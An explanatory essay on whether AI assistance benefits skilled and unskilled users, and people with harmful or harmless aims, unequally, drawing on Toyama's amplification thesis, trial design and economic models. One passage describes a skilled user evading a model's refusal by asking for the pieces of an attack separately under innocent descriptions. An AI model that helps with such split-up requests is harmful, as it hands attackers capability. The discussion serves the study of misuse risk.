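# Whether AI assistance amplifies users' existing capacities and intentions unequally

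## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People can gain very different amounts from the same AI model. How much they gain may depend on what they could already do and what they want to do. Economists study this among office workers, while biosecurity researchers worry about it among people who might want to build a weapon.

Four people receive the same AI model on the same day. Two are professional programmers and two have never written code. One programmer and one beginner want to build a booking website for a small hotel. The other two want to break into that hotel's existing system and copy guests' card details. Which of the four gains most from the model?

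The AI in such a case is usually a large language model, which is a model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). An AI agent is a model with a memory and tools such as a web browser, so it can carry out a task of many steps itself instead of only advising the user. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update from the AI testing organisation METR, reported that public models were quickly getting better at the kinds of task that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the models were still weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design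 new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful.

Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, made a similar comparison with older technology. A university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village each get a PC with an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. Toyama expects the researcher to raise far more because of education, social ties and organisational ability. Since the PCs are identical, the difference has to come from the people. This is a convincing argument about who would raise more money, but it doesn't show who would gain more from the PC, because the researcher would probably raise more than the farmer even without one. Comparing their gains also requires knowing how much each would raise without a PC.

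### Capacity and intent are separate questions

The hotel example combines two questions. The first is whether the programmers gain more or less than the beginners, and the second is whether the people with harmful aims gain as much as the people with harmless ones. Answering one does not answer the other, as the invented scores below show. Each score is how much of the job a person completes, out of 100.

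| User | Internet only | With AI, if only capacity matters | With AI, if only intent matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, building the website | 70 | 80 (+10) | 90 (+20) |
| Beginner, building the website | 10 | 40 (+30) | 30 (+20) |
| Programmer, breaking in | 70 | 80 (+10) | 72 (+2) |
| Beginner, breaking in | 10 | 40 (+30) | 12 (+2) |

An AI model that writes working code for anybody, for any purpose, would produce something like the middle pattern. Beginners gain three times as many points as programmers, and burglars gain exactly as much as builders. The last pattern fits a model that refuses most requests to attack a computer system. Gains then depend almost entirely on the user's purpose, regardless of skill. If the model is open-weight, so that anyone can download its files and run it, the maker cannot refuse requests and the last pattern becomes less likely. Intent could still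 matter for other reasons. For example, better code does little to help a thief turn stolen card numbers into money without getting caught.

Capacity and intention can also interact. Suppose the model refuses a beginner who asks outright how to rob a hotel, but helps a programmer who knows how to ask for each piece separately under an innocent description. Among people with harmful aims, only the skilled would then benefit, even if skill made no difference to how much other users benefit.

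### The main terms

*Capacity* is what a person or organisation can achieve without the technology. It includes money, contacts and equipment as well as skill, so a programmer with a fast computer and experienced colleagues has more capacity than an equally skilled one working alone on a borrowed laptop. *Intent* is what a person wants to achieve, whether harmless or harmful. The programmer who builds the hotel's website and the one who robs the hotel may have the same capacity and differ only in intent. Toyama makes the same distinction and argues that technology multiplies people's capacity to do what they already intend.

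A *novice* has little or no training in the task at hand, and an *expert* has professional training in it. Both terms depend on the task, so a heart surgeon setting up a web server is a novice. Researchers define the terms differently, and an undergraduate biologist and a person who last studied biology at school could both count as novices in a laboratory study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore asks researchers who claim to have tested novices to state how they defined the group.

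*Baseline performance* is how well a person did before receiving the technology, such as a programmer's score on an earlier coding test. Experiments mostly use it as a stand-in for capacity because test scores are much easier to collect than information about people's money and contacts. Some researchers use "baseline" to mean a comparison group that never gets the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against confusing the two, because a person's own earlier score cannot show what would have happened without the AI.

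*Uplift* is the difference between what a user achieves with AI and what the same kind of user achieves with the best other tools, usually the internet. The beginner in the table's middle pattern completes 10 points of the website with a search engine and 40 with the AI model, so the uplift is 30 points. Uplift can also be zero or negative if the model wastes the user's time or misleads them.

The word "uplift" is used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contrasts the research institute RAND, which counts any rise in human performance as uplift, with the UK AI Safety Institute, which uses the word for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over an earlier one, which involves no human user. The paper prefers "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement.

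It is also hard to keep AI out of the internet-only comparison group. Search engines now build AI into their results, and people in this group can open a chatbot at home, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out. Both help the group do better than it would without AI. A small measured uplift may therefore mean that the AI adds little, or that both groups had access to AI.

Two more terms describe why one user might gain more than another. AI is a *complement* to skill when it helps skilled users more. For example, if a model proposes ten repairs for a faulty program and only two work, a programmer can pick out those two, which a beginner can't do. AI is a *substitute* for skill when it supplies what the user lacks, and so helps less skilled users more. A model that writes a working web page gives a beginner something they couldn't have made, while it saves a programmer an hour. The same model can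 be either, depending on the task.

### How a trial can show who gains more

Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not reveals little about the AI's effect, because early adopters tend to be more skilled and motivated to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers might recruit 200 people, give a random half of them the AI model and the other half only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the average results. Because the groups were formed at random, they should be alike in everything except the AI. If the results differ by more than luck would plausibly produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI. They call this difference the average treatment effect.

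An average can hide a great deal. If novices gain ten points and experts lose ten, a trial with equal numbers of each will find an average effect of zero. To see what lies underneath, researchers measure skill before anyone receives the AI, work out the effect for each group and subtract one from the other:

(novices with AI − novices without) − (experts with AI − experts without)

In the table's middle pattern, this comes to (40 − 10) − (80 − 70), or 20 points in the novices' favour. Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. An interaction may appear when the effects are measured in points but not when they are measured in percentages, or the reverse.

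Trials score people in different ways, so researchers often convert the results into standard deviations (SDs) to compare them. The SD measures how widely a group's results spread around the average. When results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. On a coding test with an average of 60 and an SD of 10, a gain of 4 points is 0.4 SD, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 65% of it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests that researchers with no better information should plan for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 SD.

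Any trial measures an interaction less precisely than it measures the average effect. With N people in two equal halves, each average comes from N/2 people, and the variance of the difference between them (the square of its typical error) is 4σ²/N, where σ is the SD of the scores. Splitting each half into equal numbers of novices and experts gives four averages from N/4 people each, and the variance of the interaction is 16σ²/N. The typical error is twice as large, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people, which is also the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

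By convention, a result is statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a trial needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 SD. It needs about 800 for the same chance of detecting a 0.4 SD gap between novices' and experts' gains, and over 3,000 if the gap is 0.2 SD. With 200 people, the chance of detecting the 0.2 SD gap is about one in ten. So when researchers report no difference between novices' and experts' gains, the most likely explanation is often that the trial was too small to detect one.

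The opposite mistake, inferring a difference between groups that isn't there, is also common. Suppose a trial has 160 novices and 40 experts, and both groups gain exactly 0.4 SD from AI. The novices' gain will be statistically significant and the experts' will not, only because there are fewer experts. A careless reader would conclude that AI helps only novices. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard for reporting randomised trials, explains that the analysis should instead test whether the two effects differ from each other (a test of interaction). It cites a survey of 50 trial reports in which 35 included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those 35 used such a test.

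The more subgroups researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. If they divide participants by age, sex, education, experience and so on to make twenty independent comparisons, they have about a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if AI affects everybody equally. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a plan for a review of such analyses, describes the risk as greatest when researchers search for significant results after collecting the data. A difference between novices and experts is more credible if the researchers wrote down beforehand that they would test for it.

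Even a large, well-planned trial leaves some doubt about subgroups, because researchers can randomly assign the AI but not skill. Experts may also be older than novices, or more used to AI tools, and either could explain why they gain more or less. Experts who already do a task almost perfectly have little room to improve, so the AI will seem to help beginners more, when a harder task might have shown the reverse. Some of the people who score worst on a first test were just having a bad day and will do better on the second without help, an effect called regression to the mean. A comparison of weak performers' scores before and after they got the AI would mistake this effect for a benefit of the AI, so they should be compared with weak performers who did not get it.

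Intent is much harder to study this way. Researchers can measure skill beforehand, but they cannot ethically recruit people who mean harm and give half of them a better tool. Studies of misuse instead rely on volunteers who attempt a harmless version of the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cautions that incentives may dramatically affect how participants perform, and a paid volunteer presumably gives up sooner than a committed attacker. Researchers can therefore learn a fair amount about capacity from trials, but they need to look largely elsewhere for evidence on intent.

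### More dangerous people, or worse attacks

Whether AI helps stronger or weaker users more affects whether weaker workers catch up or fall further behind, and what sort of danger to prepare for from misuse. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes two ways AI could increase the threat of biological attacks. It could lower the barriers, so that more people can do what only a few can do now, or raise the ceiling, so that the most capable attackers can do more damage than anyone can today. Sandbrink expected language models mainly to lower the barriers and specialised biological design tools mainly to raise the ceiling. The worst outcome, in Sandbrink's view, would be the two combining to let many people do this greater damage. The distinction is useful regardless of which tools have which effect, and it also applies to computer crime.

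The expected harm is roughly the number of people able to carry out an attack, times the share who try, times the damage per attempt. AI assistance increases the number of capable people if it mainly helps novices, and the damage per attempt if it mainly helps experts. The first case calls for watching or restricting a great many ordinary users, while the second calls for focusing on a small number of skilled people and preparing for attacks worse than any so far.

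Which of these happens depends on more than the size of the uplift, because an attack usually has to reach some minimum standard to work. Suppose that breaking into the hotel's system takes 75 points out of 100. In the table's middle pattern, the beginner gains 30 points, reaches 40 and still fails. The programmer gains only 10, reaches 80 and gets in. All of the new danger therefore comes from the programmer, even though the beginner gained three times as much. If a later model lifted beginners to 76, they would suddenly be able to break in too, and there are far more beginners than programmers.

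## The claim that technology multiplies what is already there

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama moved to Bangalore in 2004 to start a research group for Microsoft. Over more than five years, Toyama worked on or oversaw more than 50 projects that used digital technology to help poor communities. Toyama told Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that most of them succeeded as research but changed nothing in the real world. Toyama's newspaper article *How the human condition limits the power of technology* reports that pilot projects generally did well while dedicated researchers and capable partners ran them, but that the same gadgets did nothing, and sometimes did harm, once indifferent administrators and badly run organisations took over. Toyama came to call this pattern the Law of Amplification.

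The pattern fits the law, but it could have other explanations. For instance, researchers may choose pilot sites where success is likely.

### The argument

Toyama's 2011 paper, which contains the comparison of the researcher and the farmer, makes the general case in roughly four steps:

1. Technology multiplies what people can do, in the direction of what they already want to do.
2. It therefore cannot replace ability or good intentions where they are missing.
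3. People and institutions differ greatly in ability, often to the advantage of those who are already rich and powerful.
4. Technology therefore tends to widen the gaps between them.

Together these claims make up the amplification thesis. Toyama contrasts it with the belief that technology adds a fixed benefit wherever people use it. Suppose a new program shows nurses which children are due for a vaccination. If its benefit were fixed, every clinic that installed it might vaccinate 50 more children a month. If the program instead multiplies what a clinic already does, a good clinic might go from 200 children a month to 250, while a clinic whose nurses never turn up would stay at zero.

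For the last step, Toyama also has to assume that people with more ability get more out of technology. If the program instead doubled the work of weak clinics and barely helped strong ones, it could narrow the gap and still be a multiplier. The paper supports this assumption with examples and earlier research, not with its own measurements.

The earlier research is on mass media, politics and schools. In 1970, Phillip Tichenor and colleagues proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis, which holds that better-educated people absorb more from the same mass media coverage, so the difference in knowledge grows. They suggested this happens because better-educated people learn more easily, already know more of the background, are more socially integrated and are more likely to look for information.

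Philip Agre, who studied the internet's role in politics, thought the internet's effect on power depends on the institutions and people already there, so he considered it a mistake to ask whether it concentrates power or spreads it. In his words, "the Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". Toyama adds that the internet has made it easier to find political information and form coalitions, but mostly for people who were already involved in politics.

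Mark Warschauer studied computers in schools in the United States and abroad. According to Toyama, Warschauer consistently found that computers could improve teaching in well-run schools with strong teachers, but had no effect or did harm in schools that were struggling with the basics.

These three lines of research support different claims. Under the knowledge gap hypothesis, everyone may gain, but by different amounts. The struggling schools in Warschauer's research gained nothing or lost ground, which is much closer to Toyama's second step. Agre's argument is about the direction of political change and implies little about how much anyone gains. A study could therefore confirm the knowledge gap hypothesis and still count against Toyama, if people with very little education learned less than others but still learned something useful.

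### Why the better-off gain more

Toyama gives three reasons why technology would favour people who are already ahead, namely unequal access, unequal capacity and unequal motivation.

Access is unequal partly because computers cost money to buy, run, repair and replace. Companies also design their products for customers who can pay. They build most hardware for air-conditioned offices with a steady power supply, and write most software in the languages of large, rich populations. Africa has an estimated 2,000 or more languages, but almost all the software used there is in European ones. People don't buy products that don't suit them, so companies have little reason to start designing for people who aren't already customers.

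Governments and charities can make access to computers more equal by giving them away, but the recipients will still differ in capacity. A job-search website, for example, is more useful to someone with a strong CV, and educational software is more useful to a pupil who learns quickly and has a good teacher.

People's motivation differs too. Surveys of villages with a shared PC found that young men mostly used it to play games and watch films or pornography. Many learned the fiddly steps for moving a YouTube video onto a phone, but ignored language lessons that might have raised their income. Toyama doesn't blame them, since well-paid office workers also relax with their phones after work. People who have spent their lives farming half an acre, where pests and weather affected the harvest more than effort did, may also have learned that effort is pointless.

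The young men wanted entertainment and the PCs gave them plenty of it, as the thesis would predict, so it is odd to count this as a failure of technology to amplify. The PCs failed only by the standards of the people who had paid for them and hoped for better health or higher incomes. Whether a technology "works" therefore depends on whose intentions the researcher considers.

### Telecentres

Toyama's main example is the telecentre, a kind of internet café that governments, charities and companies set up in poor and mostly rural areas to speed up development. Supporters hoped telecentres would bring distance education, medical advice and honest government services to villages. One paper suggested they could double rural incomes, and several people called for one in each of India's 640,000 villages. There were some successes. A telecentre in southern India connected a farmer by video to a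 university expert, whose advice saved an okra crop and over a hundred dollars. An operator in northern India tripled their income by opening a computer training centre.

Most telecentres did not earn enough to cover their running costs, which were over $100 a month in a typical rural area, and many closed within months or years. Toyama traces the failures to the same three inequalities. Fees kept out the poorest people, and telecentres in India often stood in the upper-caste part of the village, which excluded lower castes. Most customers were educated young men, because few others could use a PC or read the European languages that dominated the internet, and these customers mostly wanted entertainment.

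The telecentres that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Toyama concludes from earlier studies that the best single predictor of success was a capable, motivated person with a stake in the telecentre. Such a person, often called a local champion, finds money, gets training and advertises.

This finding fits the thesis, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Toyama acknowledges that the research on telecentres is limited in rigour and scale. Researchers who visit a thriving telecentre will probably find somebody energetic in charge, and may call that person a champion partly because the telecentre is thriving. To find out how much champions matter, researchers would have to rate the operators before the telecentres opened and then see which telecentres survived. Even that wouldn't show that the technology multiplied a champion's abilities,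 because the same person might have succeeded just as well with a shop.

American public libraries also offer free internet access, with better results than telecentres. Toyama reports that they are generally thought to do good, particularly for people on low incomes, and attributes the difference to America's higher levels of education and stronger institutions. That could explain why libraries do better, but not why poorer people within the United States would benefit in particular.

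In a comment on a blog post in *Boston Review* by the ICT4D Jester, Toyama's satirical alter ego, Pedro Ferreira suggested that this may be because wealthier people already have computers at home, so a library computer adds little for them. (ICT4D stands for "information and communication technology for development".) If so, projects aimed at poor people could slow the widening of the gap even if technology in general widens it. The Jester agreed that this can happen when the institutions running a project are committed to helping the poor, but thought that building people's abilities would help more.

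### The Boston Review debate

In November 2010 *Boston Review* published a forum on whether technology can end poverty. Toyama wrote the main essay, and most of the eight respondents defended the use of technology for development to some degree, according to Inside Higher Ed.

Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of One Laptop per Child, disagreed most strongly. His charity had distributed about two million laptops, mostly in South America, Africa and the Caribbean. At a public debate that December, reported in MIT News' *Tech support?*, he described children who had used computers to teach their parents to read. This would be a serious problem for Toyama's second step if it happened in places without decent schools, but it was an anecdote. Rachel Glennerster, who ran a centre for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, said that the centre's researchers had offered to test the laptops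 and that the charity had refused. Negroponte answered that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had already assessed the programme favourably.

Negroponte also said that technology projects had failed because people ran them badly, not because of the technology. Toyama would agree with almost all of this, but he took it to mean that technology is not enough without people who can run the project, while Negroponte took it to mean that the technology was sound. A list of failed projects cannot settle that disagreement, because both men expect badly run projects to fail.

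The laptops cost about $1 per child per week, whereas treating a child for intestinal worms cost about 50 cents a year and also improved school attendance and achievement. This comparison is a good reason to be careful about buying laptops, but it has little to do with amplification, because a laptop could help every child equally and still be poor value.

Jenny Aker, an economist who studied mobile phones in Niger, objected in Boston Review to how Toyama measured success. Toyama had pointed out that technology spread while poverty rates stayed the same. In Niger, phones spread while poverty rose, but nobody knows how much poverty there would have been without them. Toyama's closing reply nonetheless made a similar argument about the United States, where poverty had stayed at around 13% through four decades of computers and mobile phones. Aker's objection applies there too. At most, the American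 figures show that technology did not end poverty by itself, which is a much weaker claim than the amplification thesis.

In another thought experiment, Aker compared two people who receive money from relatives by phone. One gets $500 a month, which is 25% of their income, and the other, a farmer, gets $10, which is 80% of the farmer's income. The first person gains more dollars, but Aker thought the gain relative to income mattered more, and the farmer's relative gain is larger. Who gains more can therefore depend on how the gain is measured, although most of the benefit here comes from the relatives' money rather than the phone.

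Other respondents questioned whether technology always needs capable people behind it. Dean Karlan, an economist, agreed with nearly everything in the essay but argued in Boston Review that some tools, such as technology that spreads information about market prices, help regardless of how competent or well-meaning the organisation behind them is. In a 2011 paper, Toyama accepts that phones can make markets work better, and argues that they spread so easily because they multiply a desire and ability to talk that nearly everybody already has.

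This is a reasonable explanation, but it weakens the fourth step. If a tool requires only an ability that almost everyone has, people's other abilities may not affect how much they gain from it. Designers can also change how much ability a tool requires. The political scientist Archon Fung argued in Boston Review that motivation and capacity "cannot be understood apart from particular technologies". Fung's three-year-old son could find and play a favourite game on an iPhone, which few toddlers could have done on an older computer. He proposed that engineers deliberately create tools that are especially useful to the least advantaged.

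Toyama doubted that this would work, because powerful tools have many uses and the rich and skilled will make better use of them. The Jester (2010), in *Ideas Matter*, compared technology to a baseball bat. A better bat does nothing for a malnourished person who is blind in one eye and has never played. It helps all players without such problems, but it helps the better ones more. Giving the best bats to the worst players would help them, the Jester wrote, but Ichiro Suzuki would still outbat the Jester. That is surely true, but it compares how well the two players bat rather than how much a better bat improves their batting. Toyama's comparison of the researcher and the farmer has the same weakness.

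Ignacio Mas, who worked on financial services for the poor at the Gates Foundation, attributed the success of the Kenyan mobile-money service M-PESA to marketing, distribution and branding, but added in Boston Review that it also depended on instant electronic records. Toyama took the first point as support for the thesis, but the second suggests that neither the business skill nor the technology would have been enough alone.

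### Whether any result could count against the thesis

Aker gave a more direct counterexample from a literacy project in Niger. Women there had much less education than men, yet they learned faster with mobile phones than the men did. Aker thought the phones added less for men because men travelled more and had other chances to practise reading.

Toyama replied that the phones had supplemented an intensive eight-month literacy programme run by a charity, Catholic Relief Services. They had helped an effective programme do better, which is what amplification means. But if every success with technology can be credited to competent people nearby, and every failure to their absence, no result could count against the thesis.

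Toyama's interpretation does predict, however, that phones would have taught people little without the classes. Testing this would take four groups: one with neither phones nor classes, one with only phones, one with only classes, and one with both. The invented scores below show how many points each group might gain on a reading test.

| Group | If phones multiply the effect of classes | If phones add a fixed benefit | If phones can replace classes |
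|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phones only | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Classes only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 22 |

In both of the first two patterns, the classes that used phones did 10 points better than those that did not. This comparison can show that phones helped, but not whether they multiplied the effect of the classes or added to it. Distinguishing the two requires the group with phones and no classes. So the success in Niger is consistent with Toyama's account but is only weak evidence for it.

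Toyama's reply also didn't address the women's results. Crediting Catholic Relief Services doesn't explain why the women, who were less educated, would learn faster than the men in the same programme. But the women might have learned faster even without phones, so Aker's finding contradicts the claim that people with more capacity get more from technology only if phones raised the women's scores more than the men's.

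At the December debate, Glennerster raised vaccines as a different kind of hard case. A vaccine protects a child whether or not the parents can read. The Jester called vaccines a "partial counterexample" because they are hard to use for harm, but still thought the thesis applied, since poor countries with weak health systems often fail to deliver them. This defence changes whose capacity matters. The vaccine makes up for something the child and parents lack, but it depends on the abilities of the people who store and deliver it. The Jester also wrote in the same post that "someone somewhere in the system" must want to solve the problem, whether a minister, an entrepreneur or a group of mothers. So many people could qualify that it would be hard to find a success that no competent person had wanted.

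Intent is just as easy to identify after the event. Ferreira asked the Jester how anyone could know in advance which intentions a technology would magnify, when a militia and the people it oppresses may both have phones. Fung pointed out that people often discover what they want from a technology only after they have it. The companies that brought phones to Africa probably didn't expect farmers to use them to compare prices.

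To make the thesis testable, researchers have to decide beforehand who the users are, what they are trying to do and how well they can do it without the technology. It could then read as follows: *among people with equal access to a technology and the same goal, those who do better without it gain more from it, and those who can do almost nothing without it gain almost nothing.*

A trial could refute the first half of the claim by finding that weaker users gained at least as much as stronger ones. It would need enough people and a hard enough task for a fair comparison, and the researchers would have to decide in advance whether to measure gains in points or percentages. The second half is false if people with no relevant skill, and no skilled help, use the technology to do something they could not do before.

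The skill of the engineers who made the tool must not count as the users' own. Otherwise, a calculator that lets a child divide large numbers would only amplify its designers' arithmetic, and the thesis would again be impossible to refute. But under this version, bad managers or corrupt officials can't explain a failure, so it leaves out much of what Toyama saw in India. The right user to study might be a clinic in one trial and an individual nurse in another, as long as the researchers choose before they see the results.

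Toyama's best success story shows why it is important to look at places without capable organisations. Digital Green, which began as one of the Microsoft projects, teaches farmers better methods with videos of other local farmers. According to The Jester, it was ten times as cost-effective as conventional farm advice at persuading farmers to adopt good practices. Toyama says the number of groups already giving farmers good advice limits its spread. Digital Green operates only where such groups exist, so its record can't show how much the videos would achieve without them.

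### Toyama on AI

Toyama has applied the argument to AI in an essay on AI and the Law of Amplification, part of Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues' *AI in Arts and Entertainment*. The University of Michigan School of Information, where Toyama teaches, announced the essay in September 2023 under the headline "AI amplifies the good and the bad in society".

AI is a harder case for the thesis than the PC was. In a March 2023 podcast quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information, Toyama said that AI can "not just mimic human beings but possibly outdo them in a variety of ways" and that its effects would be very hard to predict. A language model can write an appeal for donations, which the farmer's PC could not do. The farmer would still have to want to raise money and find people to send the appeal to, but writing it would no longer require the researcher's education. If AI can do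 a task better than its user, the claim that technology cannot make up for missing ability is in doubt, at least for that task.

In 2026 Toyama's main worry, apart from AI that escapes human control, was that people would get everything they want and be worse off for it. "We lose something in not doing it ourselves," Toyama told Hindi, about letting ChatGPT write first drafts. Toyama bans laptops and phones in some courses and gives quizzes on paper. This concern goes beyond the 2011 argument that technology multiplies the abilities people bring to it. If students who let a model write their drafts never learn to write well, the technology has also changed those abilities. A trial that lasts an afternoon would measure the improvement in the drafts but would be too short to detect the effect on students' ability to write.

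## What it means for gains to be unequal

Toyama's thesis is about multiplication, so arithmetic can show some of its consequences. Suppose two people attempt the same job, and without help one scores 20 out of 100 and the other 80. The absolute gap is 60 points, and the relative gap is 4 because the stronger person scores four times as much. The table shows what four kinds of AI help would do.

| Help | Weaker user | Stronger user | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
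|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 60 | 4.0 |
| Adds 10 points | 30 | 90 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Multiplies the score by 1.25 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 4.0 |
| Guarantees at least 70 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Gives advice that only the skilled can sift | 18 | 92 | 74 | 5.1 |

Suppose two users score 20 and 80 without assistance. An additive tool that corrects ten points' worth of slips in anyone's work raises the weaker score by 50% and the stronger one by 12.5%. A multiplier that raises both scores by 25% adds 5 points to the weaker score and 20 to the stronger one. Whether either tool benefits the two users equally or favours one of them depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages.

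An AI that writes a complete answer worth 70 points sets a guaranteed minimum, because anyone can hand that answer in. The stronger user scores higher by ignoring it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that much of the levelling in experiments on simple writing tasks may come from people who paste in the AI's text with little or no change.

In the last row, suppose the AI makes ten suggestions. Six are good and add 2 points each, and four are bad and subtract 3.5 points each. The weaker user can't tell which are good, so they accept all ten and lose 2 points overall. The stronger user accepts only the good ones and gains 12. *Verified, not generated* (2026) makes a similar distinction among the published experiments. Gaps narrowed where the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. They widened, or people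 did worse, where users had to decide for themselves what to accept.

### When a multiplier widens the relative gap

In the 2011 paper, Toyama concludes that technology helps "the rich get proportionately richer". An equal multiplier widens the absolute gap, from 60 points to 75 in the table, but the stronger user still scores exactly four times as much as the weaker one. Toyama's conclusion therefore also requires that people with more capacity get a larger multiplier. If AI multiplied the weaker score by 1.1 and the stronger one by 1.25, the results would be 22 and 100, and the ratio between them would rise from 4 to about 4.5. Toyama's three inequalities could produce such a difference in multipliers, but amplification alone doesn't guarantee it.

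Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, combine addition and multiplication in one formula. Leaving out a constant for the task, it is:

output = h(1 + βA) + αA

Here h is the worker's skill, A is the AI's capability, and α and β are the strengths of the adding and multiplying parts. In the paper's main case β is zero, so a novice and an expert who send the same request get drafts of the same quality, and the expert's advantage lies only in the editing. As the AI improves, average output rises while the differences between workers stay the same size, so the relative gap shrinks.

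Among customer-support agents, the bottom fifth gained 35% and the top fifth almost nothing (see *Where AI helps weaker performers most*). If AI had added the same amount to everyone's output, and the top agents were twice as productive as the bottom ones, the top agents would have gained 17.5%. Their gain of almost nothing looks more like the effect of a guaranteed minimum, which raises only output that would otherwise fall below it.

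When AI assistance both multiplies users' scores and adds a fixed amount to them, the absolute and relative gaps between users can move in opposite directions. For example, multiplying scores of 20 and 80 by 1.1 and then adding 10 gives 32 and 98. The absolute gap grows from 60 to 66, while the ratio of the higher score to the lower falls from 4 to about 3.1.

Chen and Meng state that the relative gap shrinks in such mixed cases only if the adding part is large enough, but under their formula any common addition narrows the gap, however strong the multiplier. Dividing everyone's output by (1 + βA) leaves the ratios between workers unchanged and gives h + αA/(1 + βA), where the added term keeps growing as the AI improves. The relative gap can widen only if AI multiplies a skilled person's work by more than an unskilled person's, which Toyama's argument also requires. Chen and Meng expect this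 in work such as difficult medical diagnosis and complex legal strategy, where AI builds on an experienced person's judgement.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) assume that AI substitutes for skill at carrying out a task and may or may not complement judgement. In their model, the ability to spot opportunities to start or improve something always complements AI. A novice at the work could therefore still gain a lot if they are good at spotting such opportunities.

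### Jobs with several steps

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to succeed. Suppose a job has five steps, and a novice succeeds at each with probability 0.5 and an expert with probability 0.9. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, the novice finishes the job 3% of the time (0.5⁵) and the expert 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

| Help | Novice finishes | Expert finishes | Who gains more points |
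|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 59% | |
| AI halves every failure rate | 24% | 77% | Novice (21 against 18) |
| The same, but one hands-on step gets no help | 16% | 73% | Expert (14 against 13) |
| AI makes four steps certain, and the hands-on step gets no help | 50% | 90% | Novice (47 against 31) |
| AI saves enough time to try every step twice | 24% | 95% | Expert (36 against 21) |

In the second row, the AI removes the same proportion of both people's failures, but the novice gains more because the novice fails more often without help. If the AI leaves just one step without help, the expert gains more in absolute terms. The novice still gains more in relative terms, becoming five times as likely to finish, while the expert becomes only about 1.2 times as likely.

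The result also depends on how hard the hands-on step is. If novices managed it only 10% of the time, they could finish at most 10% of jobs, however good the AI was at everything else, while experts could still reach 90%. The last row also assumes that people notice when a step has failed. A novice who doesn't notice won't try again, so the expert's lead would be even larger.

An AI agent can also do several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which a person checks only the last step of each run. Longer runs need less checking but are more likely to go wrong somewhere. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time completes four in a row 41% of the time, and at 95% per step it completes 81%. Better AI may therefore make little difference until longer runs become worthwhile, and then the way people do the job can change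 abruptly. A step that a person must do by hand is especially disruptive in the middle of a job because it splits the run in two. The model is about firms' costs rather than novices and experts, but it allows for a less skilled worker to check the final output of steps that skilled workers used to do.

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) shows that the direction can reverse as AI improves. In its simplest model, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at each. Workers hand a task to the AI only if it does the task better than they do. Without AI, a weaker worker with a skill of 4 at both tasks produces 4, and a stronger worker with a skill of 9 at both produces 9.

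An AI with a skill of 9 at the first task raises the weaker worker's output from 4 to 6 and leaves the stronger worker's at 9, so the absolute gap falls from 5 to 3. If the AI's skill rises to 36, both workers use it and produce 12 and 18, and the gap grows to 6. They now differ only in their skill at the second task, which the AI can't do, and better work on the first task makes that skill more valuable. The relative gap, measured as the ratio of their outputs, falls from 2.25 to 1.5 when the AI's skill is 9 and is still 1.5 when it is 36.

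The gains are distributed differently when the people who are good at one task are bad at the other. For example, suppose a chemist with a skill of 16 at chemistry and 1 at coding produces 4, and a programmer with 1 at chemistry and 9 at coding produces 3. An AI that codes at level 9 triples the chemist's output and does nothing for the programmer. The more productive worker gets all the gain because the AI happens to supply the skill that worker lacks.

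It therefore matters whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at another. In an American sample of 1,618 people, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between maths and verbal scores on a university admissions test, where 1 would be a perfect match. Earlier estimates for mental and manual skills run from about –0.4 to 0.1, so people with strong mental skills are not reliably good with their hands. A firm that hires people of similar overall ability will tend to employ some who are better at one task and some who are better at the other, so an experiment inside one firm may give a different result from one on the general public.

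Benzell and Myers list ten experiments, seven of which found that AI narrowed gaps between workers. They suggest this happened because the AI was better than the weakest workers but not the best, and because people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. If so, newer models that outperform the best workers could widen absolute gaps on tasks where older models narrowed them.

### From individuals to totals

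The people who each gain more from AI assistance may not add more to the total, because the groups may differ greatly in size. If 1,000 unskilled attackers and 10 skilled ones each attempt one crime, a small increase in each unskilled attacker's chance of success could lead to more additional crimes than a large increase in each skilled attacker's chance.

| | Unskilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1,000 | 10 |
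| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 20% |
| Success rate with AI | 1% | 30% |
| Extra successes | 9 | 1 |
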